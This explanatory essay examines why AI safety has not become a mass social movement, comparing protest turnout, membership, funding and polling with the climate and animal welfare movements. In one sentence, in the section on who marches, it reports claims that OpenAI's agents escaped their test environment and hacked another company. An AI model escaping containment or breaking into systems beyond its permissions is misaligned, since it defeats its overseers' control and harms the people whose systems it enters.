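# Why AI safety has not produced a mass social movement comparable to climate change or animal welfare

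## What is being compared, and what a mass movement is

AI safety is the research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many people in the field worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a danger would threaten everybody, yet marches over the dangers of AI have drawn hundreds of people, while climate marches have drawn millions. Climate work also receives far more money. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) reports that AI safety's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had given the field $330 million in total by 2023. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, estimates philanthropic funding for climate at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023 alone. These figures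 allow only a rough comparison, because the first is one funder's running total and the second is a whole sector's giving in one year.

Campos and Schiff, in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy* (Ugazio and Maricic, 2024), write that AI safety has not yet seen a social movement comparable in size to those for climate or animal welfare. They connect this gap with the field's early habit of treating the danger as a technical problem. They add that the largest AI safety movement is very small, that experts far outnumber the general public in it, and that there is little sign the public is aware of it. These claims are separable, since a small group might consist of lay people, and a group of experts might have a sympathetic public behind it. The evidence for them is also thin. On size, the chapter cites one 2023 magazine article, by Morgan Meaker,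 about a protest group that was then only months old. The claim about public awareness also fits poorly with the chapter's own account of how ChatGPT drew public attention to the risks of AI. The comparison with climate and animal welfare may well be right, but the chapter does little to establish it.

### Four things that share a name

Some of the confusion comes from the word "movement". Campos and Schiff use it for the people and organisations that work against extreme AI risk through private philanthropy. This is a funded advocacy sector of foundations, policy institutes and grant-funded nonprofits. AI safety is also a research field, whose members study how to make AI systems robust, open to inspection and faithful to human goals. Many of them work for the companies that build the systems. There is also a protest movement, in which groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI march, picket and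 sometimes block doors. General public hostility to AI is a separate category that includes anyone who resents the technology for any reason, such as lost jobs, cheating at school or surveillance.

Membership of one is a poor guide to membership of the others. A researcher at an AI company may spend her career trying to prevent a catastrophe and never consider joining a march. An illustrator may want image generators shut down immediately and regard talk of human extinction as science fiction. The illustrator's complaint fits better under AI ethics, the research and advocacy concerned mainly with present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and labour abuses.

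A mass movement is sustained collective action by large numbers of ordinary people, as distinct from a profession, a research field or a lobby. This is close to standard usage. The Commons Library's *What Is a Social Movement* quotes Charles Tilly and Sidney Tarrow, two leading scholars of protest, who define a social movement as a sustained campaign of making claims through repeated public performances, based on organisations, networks and solidarities that keep it going. These performances include marches, petitions, public meetings and lobbying. Tufts University's *Social movements* explains that participants use them to display what Tilly called worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Because numbers are only one of these qualities, a few hundred determined people might amount to a social movement, though hardly a mass one.

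McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, define a social movement quite differently, as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favours some change in society. Such a movement can exist without any organisation to represent it. Suppose that most people in a country would like AI development to slow down, but almost none of them has done anything about it. That country has a large, unmobilised movement by McCarthy and Zald's definition, but almost no movement by Tilly and Tarrow's. Asking why AI safety lacks a mass movement therefore only makes sense in Tilly and Tarrow's terms, because it might already have one under the other definition.

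McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give its organisations money or labour, and from the bystander public, who only watch. Opinion polls count adherents, but only roughly. A poll that asks people whether AI worries them measures concern, which is the share who say yes when asked. Salience is how high an issue ranks among all the issues people care about, unprompted or when they vote. Someone can be sincerely worried when a pollster asks about AI and not think about it otherwise.

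### A short history of AI safety organisations

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to hasten the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Its staff later came to think that AGI could do humanity great harm, or even cause its extinction, and from 2005 the institute worked on countering that risk. Campos and Schiff trace most of AI safety's early concepts to this institute and to the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford. Bostrom talked with members of Yudkowsky's institute on mailing lists for more than a decade. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on both groups' ideas and made the risks much better known.

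Money and technology companies came next. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, and helped to start OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy began its programme of AI grants in 2016 and paid for courses, fellowships, academic research and new organisations. Some leading researchers went to work inside the laboratories, including Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and left after 2020 to create a competitor, Anthropic. This was an insider strategy, which sought change through jobs, advice and private persuasion in companies and governments instead of public pressure, and so required very little of the public.

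OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Later that year the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement, and Campos and Schiff attribute much of the press coverage to their signatures. Signing a letter is a form of participation, though it takes less effort than almost any other.

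PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, ran a software firm and had become worried after reading Bostrom's book. The group wants to halt the development of more powerful general AI systems, at least until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its members first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in May 2024 protesters gathered in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, seeks a ban on AGI. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Such a group could produce a radical flank effect, the effect that a movement's most confrontational groups have on its moderate ones. Campos and Schiff count this among the things that AI safety has so far been unable to use, but grant that scholars still argue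 over whether it helps or harms.

PauseAI was founded eighteen years after the Singularity Institute turned its attention to AI risk. Its protesters adopted ideas that specialists had already developed, largely for one another.

### Three tools from movement research

Sociologists have studied for decades why some grievances lead to street protests and others do not. They explain the difference mainly by framing, resources and political opportunity.

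Framing an issue means presenting a problem, a remedy and a reason for the audience to act. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, call these three parts diagnostic, prognostic and motivational framing. Agreeing on a diagnosis can be difficult. American peace groups campaigning against nuclear weapons in the 1980s agreed that there was a nuclear threat but quarrelled bitterly over its cause. Some blamed the defence industry, others capitalism, moral decline, runaway technology, or one or both of the superpowers. Such quarrels also affect the choice of remedy, because what a group sees as the cause tends to narrow the solutions it finds reasonable. Groups that agree on the cause can still disagree about the remedy. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States divided into abolitionists, who wanted to end the practice, and litigators, who worked to save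 their clients one at a time.

On motive, Benford and Snow return to the nuclear campaigners, who gave each other four kinds of reason for taking part: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more the activists emphasized severity and urgency, the less they felt that anything they did would make a difference, and they relied on a sense of duty to keep going. A campaign about human extinction might run into the same difficulty, although a finding about one group of activists in the 1980s is only weak evidence about another.

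Benford and Snow also distinguish two tasks of framing. Consensus mobilisation wins people's agreement, while action mobilisation gets those who already agree to take part, or moves them "from the balcony to the barricades". A campaign can do the first well and the second badly, in which case polls will make it look stronger than it is.

McCarthy and Zald are willing to assume that every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement with followers. If so, the supply of resources (money, labour and organisation) can explain why one movement grows and another stays small, but discontent cannot. Their example is Medicare, the American programme of health insurance for the elderly. Senior citizens no doubt needed the money, but they did not band together to demand the programme. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them, but only after the legislation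 was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that old people were not complaining about their care.

McCarthy and Zald also distinguish between "classical" organisations, which draw their resources from the people who stand to benefit from their success, and "professional" ones, which appeal mainly to conscience supporters, who give without expecting to gain. Professional organisations tend to make little use of their supporters' labour. Much of the AI safety sector looks professional in this sense, although donors who fear extinction presumably expect to benefit too. A few large donors can pay for a staff, and a staff with secure funding has no pressing need to recruit large numbers of people, so it is less surprising that a well-funded cause has few marchers.

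Political opportunity concerns the world outside the movement. Groups without power usually lose, but a war, an economic crisis or a large migration can upset the calculations on which the political order rests and give them an opening. McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, applies this to the struggle of Black Americans after the Second World War. As the cotton economy declined, many Black Americans moved from Southern states where few of them could vote to seven industrial states that were widely thought to decide presidential elections. The Democratic candidate would have lost in both 1944 and 1948 if Black voters had reversed how they split their votes between the parties. The Cold War then made American race relations an international matter. Franklin Roosevelt, a liberal with enormous majorities, had declined even to support bills against lynching. His successor,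 Harry Truman, was much weaker at home and stood to lose the white South, yet in 1948 he called for the gradual desegregation of the armed forces. McAdam attributes this to the changed international setting, since domestic politics alone would lead us to expect Roosevelt to do more than Truman.

In McAdam's view, an opportunity has no effect unless people see it as one. He also thinks his colleagues have made too much of opportunity and too little of threat, which in democracies can mobilize people just as well. His point about threat allows for trigger events, which are sudden, visible harms or shocks that bring new people into a movement. But enough people still have to see the harm as a threat, and somebody has to persuade them that it is one.

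McAdam also criticises researchers for treating opportunity, organisation and framing as a static list and seldom showing how they combine. The criticism is quite relevant to a movement that has stayed small, because in hindsight one can nearly always find that it lacked a good frame, an organisation or an opening. Such a finding explains little unless larger movements had what it lacked when they were at the same stage.

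### Why climate and animal welfare are unlike yardsticks

The climate movement is best known for mass marches, while animal welfare owes its standing more to charities with large memberships and to campaigns against particular companies. Campos and Schiff, who rely on a 1998 book by the philosopher Peter Singer, describe the methods of Henry Spira, a pioneer of such campaigns who had few resources. He put pressure on firms such as McDonald's and Revlon with targeted advertisements and demonstrations, while keeping in frequent contact with their employees, until the firms made the concrete changes he demanded. This approach requires a credible threat to a company's reputation rather than huge crowds, so a count of marchers would miss most of what Spira achieved.

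The two causes also differ in who stands to gain. Animals cannot join a movement, so everyone who supports animal welfare is what McCarthy and Zald call a conscience supporter, someone who does not stand to benefit directly. Climate campaigners include many people who expect to suffer from warming themselves. AI safety resembles climate in this respect, because the danger would threaten its marchers too. But it could just as well follow Spira in its choice of targets, since, as Campos and Schiff point out, its problem comes down to the behaviour of a few corporations. AI safety might therefore fall short of the two movements in different ways, and an explanation for a shortage of marchers need not explain a shortage of paying members.

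Campos and Schiff raise a third possibility, that the closest relatives of AI philanthropy may be other elite-led efforts, such as the open-source internet community or the nuclear safety community. Hardly anyone asks why those efforts never drew crowds, so if they are the right comparison, the absence of crowds around AI safety needs no special explanation. But they match the research field and the funded sector much better than they match PauseAI, which set out to organise the public and can therefore be judged on whether it does.

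## How many people take part, and who they are

In May 2023 PauseAI protested outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Campaigners billed the event as the start of a worldwide fightback, but only two of them were running it, a 27-year-old master's student named Alistair Stewart and a 23-year-old AI research engineer named Joseph Miller. *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023) describes a banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies. Miller pointed out that concern about climate change had also started with experts, and he thought that concern about AI was now "trickling down". He has since become the director of PauseAI's British branch, whose marches draw hundreds of people, still a tiny number compared with the climate movement.

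### Turnout at AI safety marches

Growth was slow at first. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 attracted only a few dozen people, according to *Scream if you want to move slower!*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI. The article reports on a much bigger London march on 28 February 2026, which passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind and ended in an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Transformer estimates that 300 people were there at the peak. Pull the Plug, a new British campaign that organised the event with PauseAI, put the total for the whole day at 500, including the assembly. Both numbers may be right, since people come and go, but only the first measures the size of the crowd at one time. A funding appeal by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI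 is building it*, also gives 300 and calls the march the largest AI safety protest to date. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and had reason to prefer the higher number, so his use of the lower one makes it more credible.

It is less clear that all 300 should be counted as AI safety marchers. PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres across Britain that weekend, also supported the organisers. Many marchers talked about water use, copyright or the power of large companies. If half of the 300 came mainly for such reasons, the largest AI safety march up to then would have included about 150 people marching against a catastrophe. Without a survey of the crowd, the true share is unknown.

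Stop the AI Race, a group led by former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has organized most of the American marches. It asks the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. In March 2026 its supporters marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's company xAI. In a post reproduced by Financial Express (2026), Trazzi counted nearly 200 people and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

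Counts of the group's march on 11 July also vary. Financial Express gives about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s figure of over 200. These are probably conflicting estimates, since a reporter who had seen 400 people would be unlikely to write "over 200". The higher figure would make this march larger than London's at its peak, and the lower one would make it about the same size as the one in March.

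About two dozen people attended a protest in San Francisco on 17 September, according to the television station KTVU. On 14 November about 150 gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which drew on the news agency AFP's reporting from the scene. They wanted the US and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence (AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities) at their meeting the following week. A student from Berkeley who took part admitted that the movement might sound like a whisper to the public, but thought it would be loud if enough people joined in.

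London's next large march took place a week later, on 21 November. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people walked from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. Yeni Şafak also reports hundreds, and neither outlet gives a more exact figure. "Hundreds" might mean 200 or 900, so it is unclear whether the crowd was larger than February's. But PauseAI's British branch appears to have organised this march alone, whereas in February it shared the work with a group that appealed to a different public. If the two crowds were about equal, the number of people who will march specifically for a pause has probably grown.

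San Francisco's turnout has no clear upward trend. Nearly 200 people marched in March, between 200 and 400 in July, two dozen in September and 150 in November. The events had different demands and probably different amounts of preparation, so the low September figure does not necessarily mean that interest had collapsed. Miller predicted in February that the London march would look tiny compared with what came next, but none of these marches in the following nine months was clearly much larger.

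### Members, staff and money

Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care about catastrophic risk and how serious they are, but PauseAI does not regard the size of its marches as the main measure of its strength. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them that she agreed with them but asked for more public support. On their account, she lacked voters who would back her, and a better argument would not have helped. They would therefore want to know how many people write to their representatives about AI and will remember the issue at the next election, but they do not give a figure.

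They do claim a community of "thousands of supporters and volunteers" in more than 15 countries, and a first campaign that 12 national groups ran together. The numbers exclude PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders. It is also unclear what someone must do to count as a supporter, so the total could include both people who run a stall every week and people who once gave an email address.

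In the autumn of 2026, PauseAI had groups in 17 countries, and 681 people signed up as volunteers in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everybody, according to Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article that relies on the *Guardian*. That is more than twice the peak crowd in London in February, but the volunteers were presumably spread over many countries, and signing up is much easier than marching. Pull the Plug, which favours direct action such as disrupting industry dinners, had about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40 years old.

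In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, nearly four times the size of the February march at its peak. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other work. The total was reached by adding up the staff of a little over a hundred organisations, partly by guesswork, and it probably leaves out many researchers at universities. A mass movement normally has far more unpaid participants than paid staff.

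The same tally lists the equivalent of 20 full-time workers at PauseAI, which could hardly have paid that many. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI has run on under $600,000 in about three years, or at most $200,000 a year. That is at most $10,000 per worker, before any other expense. Most of the 20 must therefore have been volunteers, people working for very little, or staff of the American organisation.

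PauseAI's budget is also tiny compared with other AI safety funding. The $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given AI safety by 2023 is at least 550 times what PauseAI has had since it began. The two periods hardly overlap, so the ratio only indicates the order of magnitude. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with other parts of AI safety. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, and da Rui and Fournes were asking for donations when they wrote that their existing funds would last only until October 2026. None of them is a neutral judge of whether protest deserves more money, though it seems clear that it has received very little so far.

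Small organisations can also depend on very few donors. Pull the Plug's organisers told the *Guardian* that an anonymous person in the technology industry finances the group. Campos and Schiff warn that a movement that relies on a few wealthy donors is vulnerable if something happens to them, citing the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose business collapsed in 2022. Raising money through many small donations would offer some protection, but a group needs many supporters to do so.

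### The same measures for climate and animal welfare

The organisers of the People's Climate March in New York on 21 September 2014 first put the crowd at 311,000 and later at about 400,000. On 20 September 2019, organisers claimed that about four million people worldwide joined climate strikes led by school pupils. They claimed more than seven million for the whole week of action, including half a million at a march in Montreal on 27 September.

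Such counts are open to doubt. When climate campaigners marched through Madrid in December 2019, the organisers reported half a million people and the police 15,000. People arriving late and leaving early cannot explain a difference that large. But even the police figure is fifty times the peak crowd in London in February 2026.

Animal welfare marches have never drawn crowds this large. Press reports put one of the largest, in Tel Aviv in September 2017, at up to 30,000 people, about a tenth of the size of New York's 2014 climate march. Organisers counted about 12,000 at a march in London in August 2019.

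The movement's charities give a very different impression. PETA, an American animal rights organisation, claims more than nine million members and supporters worldwide. The RSPCA, which works in England and Wales, has had an annual income of around £150 million and roughly 1,500 staff in recent years. Much of that money pays for rescuing, treating and rehoming animals, so its income is a poor guide to how much the public will give for campaigning. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation whose many campaigns include climate change, claims more than three million members and supporters and employs several hundred people.

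| | AI safety | Climate | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single protest | London, 28 February 2026: about 300 at the peak (estimate in Transformer) or 500 over the day (Pull the Plug). San Francisco, 11 July 2026: over 200 (Hindustan Times) or about 400 (Financial Express) | Montreal, 27 September 2019: about 500,000 (organisers) | Tel Aviv, September 2017: up to 30,000 (press reports) |
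| Largest coordinated day | Rallies announced in about 20 cities, 14 November 2026 (organisers, in Enikos); no worldwide headcount | About 4 million, 20 September 2019 (organisers) | No comparable figure |
| Members or supporters | PauseAI, 2026: "thousands" (da Rui and Fournes). Pull the Plug, autumn 2026: about 300 (Srednja.hr) | Sierra Club, early 2020s: more than 3 million (its own count) | PETA, early 2020s: more than 9 million (its own count) |
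| Paid staff | Whole field, September 2025: about 1,100 full-time (rough tally of organisations) | Sierra Club alone, early 2020s: several hundred | RSPCA alone, early 2020s: roughly 1,500 |
| Yearly money | Open Philanthropy, 2016–2023: $40–50 million on average (worked out from the total in Campos and Schiff). PauseAI, 2023–2026: at most $200,000 (da Rui and Fournes) | $9–15 billion in philanthropy, 2023 (Coefficient Giving) | RSPCA alone, early 2020s: around £150 million in income |

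The biggest climate marches, in New York and Montreal, were roughly 600 to 1,700 times as large as the AI safety march in London in February 2026, based on the lowest and highest counts for each. The animal rights marches in Tel Aviv and London were about 25 to 100 times as large as the AI safety march. By this measure, AI safety is far behind both movements, but much closer to animal welfare than to climate.

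There are no worldwide totals for AI safety protests, so the ratio for coordinated days has to be a guess. PauseAI, for example, describes its May 2024 protests by the number of countries involved. Suppose that all of the roughly 20 rallies announced for 14 November 2026 took place, and that each drew as many people as San Francisco's did. This assumption is generous, since San Francisco is home to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The total would be 3,000, less than a thousandth of the organisers' figure for 20 September 2019. The estimate excludes the walkout of 20 October 2026, which is part of the wider opposition to AI.

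Membership is even harder to compare. If PauseAI's "thousands" meant nine thousand, PETA would have a thousand times as many. But PETA's total combines members with supporters, PauseAI's combines supporters with volunteers, and either organisation could count people who have done very little as supporters. The ratio could easily be several times too high or too low, though it is very unlikely to be a thousand times too high.

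AI safety seems to trail the climate movement by more in marchers than in money. Climate philanthropy in 2023 came to roughly 200 to 400 times the yearly average that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety, and the real ratio must have been lower because AI safety had other funders too. The comparison is tentative, since the climate crowd figures are organisers' counts, and if they were three times too high, most of the difference would vanish. But it fits with how the field has spent its money. AI safety's best-known protest group gets a fraction of a percent of the field's funds, so there is little reason to expect crowds in proportion to the total budget.

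### Who the marchers are

Campos and Schiff's claim that experts dominate AI safety activism was plausible in 2023, when a protest in London could consist of just two people, an AI engineer and a master's student. The 2026 marches were a hundred times as large, and there is no reason to assume that experts made up the same share of the marchers.

The people who lead the protests for a pause still tend to have technical backgrounds. Miller worked as an AI engineer, Trazzi as an AI researcher, and Fournes in quantitative finance. In 2025 Trazzi and a man named Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. According to Dazed, Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he decided that the main problem was not technical. Pull the Plug's founders have different backgrounds. Harry Atkinson was a story editor in film, and Frieda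 Lurken helped found Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience.

Descriptions of the crowds vary between marches. In San Francisco in March 2026, Transformer's writer saw "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". Some signs made sense only to people who follow the industry closely, such as one that played on "consistently candid", a phrase from the OpenAI board's 2023 statement on why it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By July, the crowd was diverse and included university students, AI professionals and long-time residents, according to the *Chronicle*'s account in Hindustan Times. One marcher, Aleesa Carbo, was a student at Johns Hopkins University, an AI researcher and a fellow of a programme that trains people for AI safety work. However, San Francisco has so many AI workers that a few would probably attend a march on almost any subject.

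The London march in February looked less like a gathering of specialists. Transformer's reporter met a musician who wanted a licensing scheme for AI, and three authors and illustrators of picture books, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI a thief. He also met Callum Burns-Curd, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence and did not want to promote the extinction of humanity. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had dominated AI news that week, and the reporter expected everyone to be talking about it, but the marchers he asked had not been following it. This is better evidence than their occupations that they were not specialists, because hardly anybody who works in AI safety could have missed the story.

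This does not show that AI safety had gained a lay following, because PauseAI had marched alongside another group with other supporters, and the illustrators may have come for that group. The London march in November is better evidence, since only PauseAI's British branch called for it. Yeni Şafak quotes three participants, aged 24, 33 and 60, who all talked about human extinction. The 33-year-old conceded twice that his fears sounded like science fiction, and pointed to the many experts who shared them. He sounds like a layman, but the article does not give his occupation or anyone else's.

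Together, these reports from the 2026 marches describe only eleven rank-and-file participants as individuals. Four worked in the arts, and three had technical training, including a former software engineer at the November protest in San Francisco. One was a student whose subject is unknown, and the other three were the Londoners whose occupations are unknown. Reporters do not choose interviewees at random and tend to approach people with good signs. Eleven such people are enough to show that the crowds included non-experts, but not to estimate what share were experts. The best evidence on sex, age and race is one writer's impression of one crowd.

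Some lay people with no stake in the technical debate now seem to be joining protest groups over catastrophic risk. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which appears to reproduce the *Guardian*'s article, describes four members of Pull the Plug planning to disrupt a dinner. One, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, had joined after reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, and after Coxon's warning. Yet the group's public appeal hardly concerns such dangers. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for a march it has called for 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres and stolen copyright among its reasons and does not mention extinction. The form invites people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. A headcount of such a march would be a poor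 measure of how many marchers were worried about losing control of AI.

Researchers have better data on the other two movements because they have surveyed participants at protests. Wahlström and colleagues (2019), in *Protest for a Future*, surveyed people who joined the school climate strikes of 15 March 2019 in 13 European cities. About two-thirds of the school-age participants were female, and most of the adults had a university education. In the classic animal rights survey, *Rights of Animals, Perceptions of Science, and Political Activism*, Jamison and Lunch (1992) questioned activists at a march in Washington in June 1990. About two-thirds were women, and the great majority were white and well educated. Gaarder (2011), in *Women and the Animal Rights Movement*, reports estimates of women's share as high as four-fifths.

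No survey of this kind appears to exist for AI safety marches. The nearest substitute is a survey of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good through careful reasoning about evidence and has supplied much of AI safety's money and talent. In 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that about two-thirds of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. But most effective altruists do not work on AI, and people who answer a community survey may never go on a march. These figures make the description of the San Francisco crowd more believable but do not confirm it.

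If that description is roughly right, AI safety is unrepresentative of the public, as the other movements were. Climate strikers and animal advocates were also much better educated than the public, but their movements still grew. AI safety differs from them in its balance of men and women. Transformer cites a 2025 report by Seismic which found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet women are scarce in the AI safety field, especially in technical jobs. AI safety may therefore be least successful at recruiting the people who worry most about AI.

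## Public concern about AI and its rank among voters' priorities

Far more people worry about AI than have protested against it. In NBC's exit poll for the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI will harm society more than it will help, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Exit polls cover only voters, but earlier surveys of all adults also found more concern than enthusiasm. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and a tenth were more excited. Republicans and Democrats are concerned at nearly identical rates, according to Pew figures cited in Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

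In a 2025 Gallup survey, which Gold also cites, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. Including this trade-off makes the question a harder test of support than asking about regulation alone. But the question also combines AI safety with data security, so someone who chose the rules may have been thinking only about data security, such as preventing leaks of medical records.

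A halt to AI research is a much stronger demand, but it too has had majority support. In 2023, a few weeks after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, the French insurer AXA surveyed the public in several countries. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026) reports that 70 per cent thought it necessary to interrupt AI research. Meindertsma founded PauseAI at about the same time, so a majority may have supported something like its central demand before the group had many members.

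### How many people expect extinction

Answers to poll questions about extinction vary widely with the wording. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That is a surprisingly high share for an idea that had been confined to specialists a few years earlier, but people can be concerned about a possibility they think is very unlikely.

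Rethink Priorities, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), asked about likelihood instead. Only 9% of its roughly 2,400 American respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI, fewer than picked any of the other four specific threats listed, which included nuclear war and climate change. Both surveys are from 2023, and the levels may well have risen since. But their results differ mainly because they asked different questions, and a newer poll that asked only about concern would leave the same doubt.

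The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in 2025. Existential risk reportedly ranked last among their worries about AI in every group the foundation identified, including the most anxious. People who rank extinction below job losses may still fear it, but if the finding is right, a campaign that opens with extinction starts with the AI risk that worries its audience least.

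### Where AI ranks among other issues

Gallup has for decades asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Because people answer with whatever comes to mind rather than choosing from a list, the question is one of the better measures of salience. Through 2025, about 1% or less of answers concerned advancing technology, the category that would include AI, while the economy, immigration and the quality of government regularly reached double figures.

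Two polling results from the 2026 midterms seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar a week after the election that AI ranked last in his firm's polling on what drove people's votes, at 1%. A pollster's remark in a webinar is weaker evidence than a published table, but this one is consistent with Gallup's results.

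The exit poll's 56% and Cygnal's 1% could easily both be right. The exit poll asked voters to rate data centers, and they could also call the economy, health care and corruption crucial. Cygnal's figure measures AI against other issues. A voter whose fourth priority is data centers could truthfully tell NBC that they were a major factor and still not appear in Cygnal's 1%. It is also doubtful whether the 56% concerns AI at all. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* describes the question as being about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers, which many people oppose because of noise or electricity bills.

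Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI ranks low among voters' priorities, or at least that congressional staff expect it to. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name the one issue they would most like to hear candidates discuss, and economic issues came top (Pew Research Center, *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). That spring, when senior congressional staff predicted which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centers (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). A member of Congress who relied on such advice would have had little reason to spend time on AI, even if many constituents told pollsters they were worried about it.

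Climate change shows the same gap. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities have found for years that roughly two-thirds of Americans are at least somewhat worried about global warming, but in recent years only about 1–3% have named the environment or climate as the most important problem in Gallup's polls. Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* let people choose as many issues as they liked. In that survey of 1,000 American adults in September 2025, 43.7% said they consider climate and the environment when voting, against 72.3% for inflation. As with AI, the share choosing climate shrinks as the question gets stricter.

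Many Americans also sympathize with animal welfare. In 2015 Gallup found that 32% of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, and another 62% thought they deserved some protection. Yet almost no one names the treatment of animals as the country's most important problem, and Gallup does not usually list it as a separate category in its published results.

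Low salience by itself is a weak explanation for the small AI marches. Climate change ranked low among Americans' priorities in 2014, yet the People's Climate March drew a huge crowd in New York that year. A march needs a small, determined group, and the average voter's priorities are a poor guide to the size of that group. Germany is a partial exception. In the autumn of 2019, when its school strikes were largest, environment and climate topped the *Politbarometer*, a regular German poll on the country's most important problems. High salience may have helped to fill those marches, but the strikes had been running since the winter and had probably helped to raise climate's salience.

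### Who ranked AI above climate

In October 2026 several outlets reported that AI had overtaken climate change as a threat for the first time. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) attributes this ranking to the world's risk experts. The claim comes from AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. AI and big data, which AXA treats as one risk, rose from fourth to first place among the experts. Among the public they rose from seventh to second, but climate change stayed first in every age group.

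According to L'ADN, 89% of the experts came from AXA itself, which would be nearly 3,900 people, and the rest came from its professional networks. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes the previous year's panel as insurance experts. Such people know a good deal about risk, but there is no reason to suppose that many of them study AI or the climate. AXA also changed both the panel and the list of risks in 2026, which may account for some of the rise. European experts ranked the risks differently from the full panel, putting geopolitical instability first, followed by climate and then AI.

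Respondents chose five risks from a list of twenty and ranked them by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. Climate change led among the public, although only 18% of people aged 65 and over and 13% of those under 45 put it first. Brice Teinturier of Ipsos pointed out that a fall to second place does not mean people have stopped worrying about a risk, since the ranking forces them to choose.

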